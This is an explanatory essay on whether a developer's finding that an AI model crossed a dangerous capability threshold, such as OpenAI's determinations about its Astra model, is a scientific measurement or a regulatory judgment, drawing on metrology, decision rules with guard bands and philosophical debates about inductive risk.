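# Is Finding That an AI Model Crossed a Dangerous Capability Threshold a Measurement or a Regulatory Judgment?

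## What it means to say that a model crossed a threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a developer or a government requires stronger safeguards or an official review. Companies that build the most advanced general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, have written thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A company or an agency makes a threshold determination when it declares whether a model has reached such a level.

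OpenAI made two of these determinations about one model within four weeks. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the "critical" threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections than any earlier model had carried, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

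The declaration of 1 September resembles a laboratory finding because testers examined a model and reported what it could do. It also resembles a licensing decision because it determined when and on what terms the public would get the model.

### Why developers adopted thresholds

The idea spread in 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that each developer state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions further work would be too dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's commitment to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever their abilities got ahead of its safety procedures.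 OpenAI followed in December and Google in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write policies of this kind. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, and nine of their policies contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how a company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability, and expensive protections are required only if a model has it. This conditional form was attractive because it spares developers of harmless models the expense and has developers agree to the protections before they have a dangerous model, when they have less reason to argue their way out.

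Thresholds can also be based on something other than capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, compares the options. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computing power than expected. A threshold based on risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of a given number of deaths, comes closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators can use such thresholds because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but nobody has such records for frontier AI. The Forum presents capability as the workable compromise because it bears on danger more directly than computing power does and is easier to measure than risk is to estimate. The Forum leaves open, among other questions, how to determine that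 a model has crossed a threshold.

Governments have since built on these voluntary policies, which METR did not intend as a substitute for regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act among the laws that drew on the companies' frameworks. U.S. Executive Order 14409 provides for designating models whose cyber abilities exceed a classified threshold.

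### What follows a crossing

Crossing a threshold usually changes the conditions under which a model can be developed or released, and seldom leads to a ban. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework in August 2026, but OpenAI's September announcement applied the existing wording. After the August finding, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, extended automated monitoring to all agentic use of the model, and delayed parts of its development and release. It planned to offer the most advanced hacking functions to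 a small group of testers at launch and widen access for defenders later.

A negative finding matters just as much. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release of a model that reaches one of the company's Critical Capability Levels. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. A finding of "not crossed" therefore ends the inquiry, and if it is wrong, no one is likely to catch the error except through monitoring after release.

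### The terms

Five terms recur in every dispute about these findings.

- A **capability evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do in some domain. An example is a set of known software flaws for which the model must write working attacks.
- **Elicitation** covers the prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training for a purpose), computing budget and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A tester elicits more when she gives the model a place to run code and fifty tries than when she asks it once.
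- A **threat model** is an explicit account of who would misuse the model, or how the model would act by itself, by what steps and with what harm. One such account has a person with an undergraduate science degree obtain, grow and release a known pathogen with the model's advice.
- **Uplift** is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with a stated baseline. If 30 novices in 100 complete a laboratory procedure with the model and 20 in 100 complete it with the internet alone, the uplift is ten percentage points.
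- A **safeguard** is any measure that makes it less likely that an ability leads to harm, such as a filter that blocks answers about growing dangerous viruses.

### Seven steps from wording to consequence

Established risk management separates several tasks that a finding such as "Astra meets the Critical threshold" combines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence, drawn from international standards. Planners first set criteria for how much risk is acceptable, analysts then estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and finally someone compares the estimate with the criteria. A threshold determination can be broken down into seven steps.

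1. **Wording the threshold.** Someone writes down which ability counts, in whose hands, and compared with what. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic technical training, relative to the tools of 2021. Google compares with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), suggests a world that has only the best models of 2023. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most frameworks compare a new model with existing AI, so that the tolerated level can creep upward with each release, and many leave it unclear whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. The three baselines quoted here do not creep, but they differ from one another.

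2. **Choosing tests that stand for it.** Nobody can test whether a model would help cause a pandemic by letting someone try, so testers choose substitutes. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the common ones. Testers may compare a model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe. They may check whether it removes a particular obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. At greater expense, they may have novices rehearse a large part of the attack in simulation, some with the model and some without.

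3. **Eliciting the model's ability.** OpenAI tests at the highest settings, with a version of the model that rarely refuses and with the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools. It still regards the outcome of any single effort as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users keep finding better methods after release. The Forum advises testers to match their effort to what a realistic attacker would invest, which makes the size of the effort depend on the threat model.

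4. **Estimating the result and its uncertainty.** Testers turn raw outcomes into a figure with a margin of error. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, the possibility that a model has met test material in training, and built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Twenty is a small number. If the flaws were a random sample of their kind, a model that exploited ten of them would have a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 73%.

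5. **Choosing a decision rule.** The rule turns the result and its uncertainty into "crossed" or "not crossed". For its automated tests OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, scores that suggest a model may have reached the level. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the real level, in case a model gets there before the next full assessment; metrologists, who study measurement, keep a comparable margin against measurement error, called a guard band. Whoever moves the rule trades one mistake for another. A stricter pass mark produces fewer false clearances, in which a dangerous model passes, and more false alarms, in which a harmless one fails.

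6. **Declaring the verdict.** At OpenAI an internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test report. It can find that the model has crossed or has not, or it can ask for deeper study, and senior management may reject its recommendations. A verdict need not be a plain yes or no. The August announcement about Astra was a cannot-rule-out finding: the company treated the model as if it had crossed because the evidence did not show that it had not.

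7. **Attaching consequences.** Someone decides what protections, delays or limits on access the verdict brings. Google leaves the specific measures open until a model reaches the level, and it takes into account how well other companies protect models of similar ability. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Two models with the same ability could therefore face different treatment, depending on what competitors had released.

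The order is logical rather than chronological. Developers generally write the threshold, and at least outline the consequences of crossing it, before the model exists.

### Three answers

On the measurement view, finding that a model crossed a threshold can be a measurement like any other. Those who hold this view can grant that choosing the wording, the tests and the consequences involves values, but they argue that steps three to six can be fixed in advance. A written protocol can specify the tools, the number of attempts, the method for producing the estimate and its margin, and the numerical rule for converting them into a verdict. Any competent tester who followed it would reach the same verdict on the same model, whether or not she wanted the model released. Similarly, a police officer can read a radar gun without repeating the value judgment that the legislature made when it set the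 speed limit. Some existing rules favor this approach. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should define risk tiers that are "measurable", and METR observed that two companies, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

On the judgment view, determining whether a model crossed a threshold means deciding how much harm is acceptable, and measurements inform that decision without settling it. Whether a model's help counts as "meaningful", for example, depends on how much extra danger the public should bear. Evaluators also make value judgments when they choose which routes to harm to leave untested, how determined an attacker to assume when setting the elicitation budget, and how many false alarms to accept for each false clearance prevented. Writing these choices into a protocol beforehand does not remove the value judgments, on this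 view, because the person who writes the protocol makes them, and someone must be accountable for them, as a licensing board is for the licences it issues.

Developers' descriptions of how they assess models give the judgment view some support. OpenAI bases its determinations partly on "holistic judgment", and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. One assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), faults OpenAI for not explicitly linking its thresholds to its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). But these facts would also fit a measurement science that is still immature. Google acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis" and says this is because the science is still developing.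 Defenders of the two views would disagree about whether the subjective part will shrink as methods improve.

A mixed view holds that the answer differs from step to step. Estimating a success rate on a fixed set of problems, with fixed tools, may be a measurement, while deciding what it means to "significantly help" a novice may be a policy choice. The answer could also differ between domains. OpenAI's testers could watch Astra break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host machine, which is close to the feared event, whereas every test in biology stops well short of the event feared there.

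If finding that a model crossed a threshold is a measurement, whoever tests most competently should do it, and an outside laboratory can check a developer's finding by repeating the tests. But if it is a judgment about how much danger other people should bear, skill at testing is not enough to entitle a company, an independent body or a government to make it.

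## What metrology requires of a measured result

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), run by eight international organisations, publishes the central documents of metrology, the science of measurement. In the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, JCGM (2012) defines measurement as a process of experimentally obtaining values that "can reasonably be attributed to a quantity". A quantity is a property that has a magnitude, such as length or the concentration of a hormone in blood. Laboratories can also classify samples by properties that have no magnitude, such as the colour of paint, but this is not measurement under that definition. A draft of the next edition, from JCGM (2023), calls such classification "examination" and covers it in a separate chapter.

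A threshold determination sorts a model into one of two classes, "crossed" or "not crossed", so it is not itself a measurement, though it may rest on one. An inspector, for example, may measure the mercury in a sample of waste water and then declare the sample legal or illegal. Metrologists call the two steps together conformity assessment. For a threshold determination to work this way, capability evaluations have to meet the same conditions as the mercury test. Testers must define what they are measuring, relate their results to a shared reference, state their uncertainty, and get results that agree with those of other laboratories testing the same thing.

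### A defined measurand

According to the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (JCGM, 2008), every measurement starts with specifying the measurand, which is the quantity the tester intends to measure. The guide gives the example of a steel bar about one metre long. Specifying the bar's length is enough for a result to the nearest millimetre, but a result to the nearest micrometre also requires specifying the temperature and air pressure. A metre of steel grows by roughly 12 micrometres for each degree of warming, so two laboratories that left the temperature unspecified could get different lengths even if both measured perfectly.

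JCGM calls this residue definitional uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the measurand's definition. It is the smallest uncertainty anyone can achieve for that measurand. Reducing it requires a fuller definition rather than a better micrometer.

Capability thresholds usually leave much more unspecified than the temperature of a bar. Suppose a threshold is set at solving half of some class of hacking tasks, and a model has a 20% chance of solving each task per attempt. A tester who allows one attempt per task will find a success rate of about 20%. A tester who allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works will find about 89%, since the chance of ten failures is 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11%. Both tested the same model, and neither made a mistake. If the wording of the threshold does not specify how many attempts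 are allowed, testing more tasks will not bring the two figures together.

A benchmark score depends on more than the number of attempts. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes it as a function of the model, the benchmark, its version, the prompting protocol, the computing budget, the judge who scores the answers and the date. A model's capability level can also depend on the required success rate. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, sorts tasks by difficulty and plots the model's success rate at each difficulty. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* defines the model's capability level as the difficulty at which this curve falls to a cut-off fixed in advance, such as 10%. A cut-off of 50% would give the same model a lower level from the same curve.

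A harder problem is that a threshold concerns what a model *can* do, while a test records what it did. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They imagine Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will fail in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. Similarly, a model that fails a task when asked plainly, but solves it when prompted to reason in steps, had the capability all along. Kevin could also succeed without the ability, by memorising these particular vases or by picking out the most worn ones, which happen to be the forgeries. They cite BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough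 words with the premises, and its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

On this account a capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. Some dispositions can be measured, such as the hardness of steel, which concerns how far a point would sink into the metal under a given load. Metrologists specify the conditions under which a disposition shows itself, and they know how to correct for departures from them. If the measurand is a rod's length at 20 °C and the room is at 23 °C, a technician can calculate the difference. But nobody has a comparable formula for converting a model's score with one set of prompts and tools into its score with the best possible set.

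A tester can therefore define the measurand as the model's success rate under a written protocol. Other testers can follow the same protocol, but the success rate is not quite what the threshold is about. She can instead define the measurand as what the model would do if it tried, which is much closer to what the public fears, but then she will not know how far her score falls short of it.

She also has to say whose capability it is. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and trained parameters, and count prompts, tools and filters as test conditions. They treat what inexperienced programmers can do with a model as a separate matter. A threshold about helping novices concerns the novices as much as the model, so its definition must specify their training, time and equipment.

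### Whether the test measures what it names

A tester can define a quantity precisely and still have picked the wrong one. Social scientists, who have long measured concepts such as democracy and ideology, call the fit between a test and the concept it stands for construct validity. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who evaluate generative AI face the same problem, and adapts a four-level scheme from political science. Researchers start with a background concept, which is everything people understand by a term. They narrow it to a systematized concept, an explicit definition of which observable things count. They then build instruments, such as scoring rules and instructions for human raters, and use them to obtain measurements. An earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues,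 2024), observes that machine-learning researchers appear to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument.

"Helping a novice make a biological weapon" is a background concept, and an evaluator who responds to it by writing a multiple-choice virology exam has gone straight from the concept to the instrument. A systematized version might be the share of people with a science degree but no virology training who complete a named series of laboratory procedures within eight weeks with the model's help, minus the share who do so with the internet alone. A virologist might object that the series leaves out the hardest step, and a legislator might object that the attackers who worry her have more training. Neither could easily have raised her objection by reading a scoring script, which is why Wallach and colleagues want the definition kept separate from the instrument.

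They list seven kinds of evidence about validity, from whether a test looks reasonable to whether its results predict what they should. For most dangerous capabilities, evaluators cannot gather the most direct predictive evidence, a record of attacks. Harding and Sharadin say that some capabilities, such as synthesizing new pathogens, may never have a good benchmark, because training a model that might have them would be dangerous. Evaluators can still check whether different tests of the same ability agree. But they cannot calibrate the step from test results to the feared event, so they have to argue for it. A test's validity also depends on what it is used for. A set of questions that is good enough for ranking chatbots may be no good for deciding whether one of them needs stronger safeguards.

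The tasks in a test also differ from the tasks that people care about. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from generalized accuracy, the success rate on the wider class of tasks that the benchmark represents. The distinction matters because the two quantities have different uncertainties, even when the same test yields both. Costa cites it as an example of AI evaluation adopting measurement science.

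JCGM's guide describes a kind of voltage standard that a laboratory can calibrate to about 2 parts in 100 million if it reports the result relative to an agreed reference value. If it reports the result in volts, the uncertainty is twenty times larger, because it then includes doubt about the reference value itself. A benchmark score with a narrow margin of error is like the first result, but a threshold that refers to "many" well-protected systems, as OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking does, requires one like the second.

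### A shared reference

A measured result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference. A series of test weights, for example, connects a shop's scales to the definition of the kilogram. Hacking ability has no unit, but JCGM does not require one. Hospitals report the hormone lutropin in "international units", which are based on a reference material from the World Health Organization. Engineers report the hardness of steel on the Rockwell C scale, which is defined by a procedure. Rockwell hardness is an ordinal quantity, so a sample at 40 is harder than one at 20, but not twice as hard. Order is enough for a threshold, because the result only has to show whether a model is above or below it.

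AI testers could follow these examples by agreeing on one set of tasks, one software environment and one scoring method as the reference procedure. Each laboratory could check its equipment by testing a stored model whose score the other laboratories already know.

Ranking models may be harder. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) draws on the mathematics of when numbers can represent a relation such as "is at least as capable as". One condition is that if model A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. For a full ranking, any two models must also be comparable. If A writes better exploits and B is better at finding flaws, neither outranks the other until someone decides how much each skill matters. Irregular's approach avoids a single ranking by defining several combinations of capabilities that could make each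 threat possible, each with its own minimum levels. A model poses the risk if it satisfies any one combination. Testers may be able to measure each capability separately, but which combinations are enough depends on the threat model.

### Agreement between laboratories

Metrologists distinguish repeatability, where one laboratory gets consistent results over a short period, from reproducibility, where results agree across different places, operators and measuring systems. Reproducibility would let an outsider check a developer's finding, but public evidence of it is thin. Costa audited a selection of public data on AI progress up to August 2026. Of 71 substantive quantitative results, 52 came from a single METR programme that estimates time horizons, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. These results share tasks and methods, so they may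 share errors, and Costa does not count them as 52 independent replications. The audit covers 62 selected systems and is about forecasting, not thresholds. But estimating one laboratory's bias requires other laboratories to measure the same models, whatever the results are used for.

Changing a test can also make old and new results hard to compare. Seven models in Costa's audit had scores on both the old and the revised version of METR's test. The revised version appeared to stretch the scale, so that a model with four times another's time horizon on the old version would have about 5.3 times on the new one. With only seven models the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval extends almost to no stretching. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models. A developer that had set a threshold in hours on the old version could not assume that the same number of hours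 indicated the same ability on the new one.

In 2025, Perrier described AI evaluation as a "wild-west of largely incommensurable practices". Practice has improved somewhat since then. Costa points to an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, that fixed the tools and computing budget, used tasks held back from the public, and adjusted statistically for each task's difficulty.

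### Uncertainty, and the judgement that goes into it

Under JCGM's guide, a result is incomplete without a statement of its uncertainty. A laboratory can calculate some components of that uncertainty from repeated observations and estimate others from experience, manufacturers' data or degrees of belief. The guide describes evaluating uncertainty as "neither a routine task nor a purely mathematical one".

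Metrologists rely on expert judgment too, so OpenAI's reliance on "holistic judgment" does not show that its determinations are regulatory judgments rather than measurements. Whether a judgment belongs to measurement depends on what it is about. A metrologist judges how far her estimate may lie from the quantity she is measuring. Whether a model's help becomes "meaningful" at five percentage points of uplift or at twenty is a different kind of question, and further study of the model would not answer it.

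The guide also warns that the stated uncertainty cannot include an error that always pushes results the same way if nobody has recognised it. In elicitation, a tester who does not know that a better prompt exists will report a margin of error around a figure that is too low. Adding more tasks will narrow the margin, but the figure will still be too low.

### The example of thermometry

Defenders of the measurement view can reply that thermometry once looked just as bad. People built thermometers for more than two centuries before anyone could satisfactorily explain what temperature was. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between, and nobody had an independent thermometer to show which was right. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared instruments of the same kind with one another. Mercury thermometers made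 from different glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them to different densities, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to derive a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. Since 2019 the kelvin has been defined by a fixed constant of nature.

The history of thermometry shows that a field can start measuring before it has settled what it is measuring, but not that every such field succeeds. Thermometry succeeded because good instruments came to agree, and later because a theory explained why. Researchers can find out whether well-made tests of hacking ability will converge in the same way. Their task is harder than Regnault's in one respect, because developers may train new models on published test questions, whereas making more thermometers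 did not change how water boiled.

Even complete success would leave part of a threshold determination untouched. No advance in thermometry settles how warm a shop may keep its milk.

### Guard bands

A laboratory that has a result and its uncertainty still needs a way to decide whether the result meets a requirement. *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024) quotes ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, which defines a decision rule as a rule for how a laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it states that something meets a requirement. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), which works to harmonise countries' rules on measurement, publishes JCGM's detailed guidance on such rules as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

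Under the most basic rule, simple acceptance, the tester only compares the measured value with the limit. When the two are very close, the chance of a wrong verdict can reach 50%. The tester can make one kind of error rarer, but the other more common, by leaving a gap, called a guard band, between the limit and the value at which the verdict changes.

In OIML's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police use a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2% of the reading. They want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. Assuming a normal distribution, the reading *v* must be at least 3.09 standard uncertainties above the limit. So *v* − 3.09 × 0.02*v* ≥ 100, which means *v* must be at least about 107 km/h. A driver whose reading is 104 km/h was probably speeding but doesn't get a ticket.

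Besides the legislature's choice of a speed limit, this example involves a judgement about how sure the police should be, which the radar reading does not determine. In OIML's next example, a screening test for a banned steroid in livestock, the required confidence is only 95%, where a suspect result leads to a further test rather than a penalty. A manufacturer that must show that its parts meet a specification puts the guard band inside the limit instead of outside it, so that borderline parts fail. OIML calls the choice of both the limit and the cutoff for the verdict "business or policy decisions". The next section discusses how the consequences of each error might justify a particular choice.

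### Eighteen tasks out of forty

Suppose a threshold is 50% success on a well-defined class of tasks. Testers draw 40 tasks at random from the class, and the model solves 18 of them, or 45%. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 31% to 60%.

Simple acceptance gives the verdict "below" because 45% is less than 50%, but this provides only weak assurance. A model whose true success rate was exactly 50% would solve fewer than 20 of the tasks 44% of the time, and would then be cleared under this rule. If the testers knew nothing about the model's ability beforehand, and so treated every success rate as equally likely, there would still be a probability of about 27% after this result that the true rate was 50% or higher.

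Suppose the testers want at most a 2.5% chance of false clearance. A model exactly at the threshold is the most likely to be falsely cleared. It would solve 13 or fewer tasks with a probability of 1.9%, and 14 or fewer with a probability of 4.0%. The testers can therefore clear a model only if it solves 13 or fewer, and this one solved 18. If they are equally strict about false alarms, then by symmetry they can declare a crossing only at 27 or more.

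| Decision rule | Successes needed out of 40 | Verdict on 18 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 19 or fewer to declare "below" | Below |
| At most a 2.5% chance of false clearance | 13 or fewer to clear | Not cleared |
| At most a 2.5% chance of a false alarm | 27 or more to declare "crossed" | Not shown to have crossed |

A model can be both "not cleared" and "not shown to have crossed". Any score from 14 to 26 gets both verdicts, and a model exactly at the threshold would score in that range 96% of the time. Even a model with a true success rate of 60% would reach 27 only about one time in five. OpenAI's August finding that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra has the same form as "not cleared". A developer that announces it has not found sufficient evidence of a crossing is using the form of the false-alarm rule. With a test this small, it could truthfully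 say this of many models that had crossed.

Once a laboratory has adopted any one of these rules, every competent tester who sees 18 successes will reach the same verdict, as the measurement view holds. But the laboratory cannot use the 18 successes to decide which rule to adopt.

More tasks would shrink the range in which neither strict rule gives a firm answer. With 40 tasks, the guard band for clearance runs from 50% down to 32.5%. To cut it to five points, the testers need 1.96 standard errors to equal 0.05. The standard error at the threshold is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), so *n* = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.05)², or about 385 tasks. They could then clear a model that solved 172 or fewer, just under 45%. The guard band shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a one-point band would take about 9,600.

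The 385 tasks must also be independent, which similar tasks are not. Suppose they come in families of ten, such as ten flaws of the same type, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 2.8 times as large (1 + 9 × 0.2), and the testers need nearly 1,100 tasks. Running the original 40 tasks ten times each would produce 400 outcomes, but they would show only how well the model does on those 40 tasks. Repeated runs could establish "below" quite firmly if the threshold covered only those tasks, but if it refers to the wider class, the testers still have a sample of 40.

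All these calculations assume that the 50% has a definite meaning. OIML restricts its procedures to quantities defined closely enough to have "an essentially unique true value". If the wording of a threshold doesn't specify whether a model gets one attempt or ten, and the success rate is 20% with one attempt and 89% with ten, a five-point guard band is too narrow to cover the difference.

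## Why the cost of error enters the verdict

A model that solves 18 of 40 tasks is "below" the threshold under one decision rule and "not cleared" under another, and the score alone gives no reason to prefer either rule. In the 1950s, philosophers of science debated a similar question about how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis. Some answered that it depends on what would happen if the scientist were wrong.

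### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the best-known version of that answer, a four-step argument, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953).

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence for it is strong enough.
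4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious it would be, ethically, to make a mistake.

Scientists make value judgments while doing science, not only when they choose what to study. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, discusses Rudner's argument for this with the example of an inspector who samples a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. She finds no fault in either sample, and the results make the two batches equally likely to be good. She might still accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, because a bad batch of vaccine could give children polio.

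Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000) explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that Hempel observed that any rule for accepting hypotheses has four possible outcomes, two right and two wrong, and that nobody can judge whether the rule is adequate without assigning a value to each outcome. For an AI model, the two wrong outcomes are false clearance and false alarm.

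A defender of the measurement view can accept all of this, as long as somebody weighs the two errors before the test. But Rudner's argument does rule out a verdict that doesn't depend on anyone's view of the stakes. Douglas notes that researchers usually take their significance level from the tradition of their field or from their statistical software. A testing body that did the same would still be trading false clearances against false alarms, but nobody would have considered whether the balance was right.

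### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey agreed that accepting hypotheses would require value judgments, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. He reasoned that the harm from an error depends on what people do with the hypothesis. The statement "This vaccine is free from active polio virus" could be about a vaccine meant for children or for pet monkeys. A physician needs more assurance than a veterinarian, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the statement once for everyone will serve one of them badly. Always using the strictest standard does not help, because it is too strict for the monkeys. The scientist should instead give both the same probability that the vaccine is free from active virus, and let each decide whether to use it.

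A body that followed Jeffrey's advice would publish a statement such as "there is a 27% probability that this model's true success rate is 50% or higher" and give no verdict. This helps when several decisions depend on the same finding. Suppose that a verdict of "crossed" leads both to better protection against theft of the model and to a six-month delay in its release. A false alarm might do little harm in the first case and a great deal in the second, so 27% could be enough to justify the extra security but not the delay. A single verdict would apply the same standard to both decisions.

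The advice is less helpful when the action is already fixed. Jeffrey grants that in industrial quality control, the context often makes clear what will follow from accepting a batch. A capability threshold is similar, because the policy containing it usually attaches some consequences to crossing it. Someone still has to declare whether the model has crossed it, and under Jeffrey's proposal that person, instead of the tester, makes the value judgment.

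Rudner had also anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. It is strong because a figure like the 27% follows from 18 successes only if the testers treat every success rate as equally likely beforehand, and they need some reason to choose that assumption over others.

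### Choices made before anyone sees a probability

Douglas argues against leaving the value judgments to others because scientists have already made some of them by the time they report a result. Her main example is a two-year study of dioxin in rats that Dow Chemical toxicologists published in 1978 and regulators relied on heavily. Pathologists classified the same slides of female rats' livers for the original study, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and they counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 had a new classification system meant to be clearer, but they still disagreed and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their re-evaluation.

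A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and one who calls them all malignant will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally spread these errors evenly across the groups, but it could not fully work in this study because the livers of rats on the two higher doses also showed recognisable signs of poisoning.

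Choosing a model for interpreting the data carried a similar risk. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than untreated rats, which might mean there is a safe dose. But with only 50 rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a one-percentage-point increase, so the dose might have seemed safe only because the experiment was small. However, eight of the nine cancerous livers at the middle dose, and all of them at the highest, also showed acute poisoning. If the poisoning caused the cancers, a safe dose is plausible, since toxicologists generally think such poisoning occurs only above a certain dose. Countries that assumed a safe dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not. A larger study would have reduced both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

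People who grade AI evaluations can face similar borderline cases. Suppose a model clearly solves 18 of 40 hacking tasks, and on four more it writes an attack that works only after the grader corrects a typo. A strict grader reports 18 successes and a lenient one reports 22. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model crossed the threshold is 27% on the first count and 73% on the second. An official given only one of these figures could not correct for the grader's choice. Douglas describes such risks as "never brought to the light of public decision-making".

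In her view, values enter only through the consequences of error. Wanting something to be true is still no reason to believe it, so a developer's wish to release a model is no evidence that the model is safe. Values also matter little when error is very unlikely. If a model solved none of the 40 tasks, few people who trusted the test would change their verdict because of the stakes.

### Hedged reports

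Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, grants that Douglas's argument would succeed if scientists had to give policymakers plain answers, such as "dioxin is carcinogenic" or "it is not", but argues that they can hedge. They can report a range, repeat the analysis under each plausible assumption, or state a result conditionally. A testing body could report 18 successes under strict grading and 22 under lenient grading. It could add that, under strict grading, the model does not qualify for clearance if the acceptable chance of false clearance is 2.5%. Betz argues that scientists can weaken such statements until they are as well established as the fact that coal burns. He defends the value-free ideal because he wants democratically legitimate institutions, not a handful of experts, to set collective goals.

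Betz's working example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge. These range from knowing enough to give a full probability distribution to understanding the process so poorly that authors should simply say so. Betz takes the guidance to mean that experts who cannot agree on a range for a quantity should give only its order of magnitude.

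Douglas answers, in later work that Betz quotes, that a statement of uncertainty can also be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is again a judgment about consequences. Betz replies that sufficiently hedged statements leave no doubt that matters in practice. He may be right about what scientists can say, but hedging makes their statements less informative. "None of the attacks we tried worked within this budget" may be beyond reasonable doubt, but it doesn't establish what a better-funded attacker would achieve. Betz also acknowledges that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty. This is a serious limitation for AI testing, where much of the doubt concerns prompts and tools that nobody has tried yet.

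One of Betz's examples of a safely hedged statement begins "We have not been able to refute". OpenAI's August announcement about Astra has the same form, so it might pass his test. But the decision to treat Astra as if it had crossed the threshold does not follow from that statement alone.

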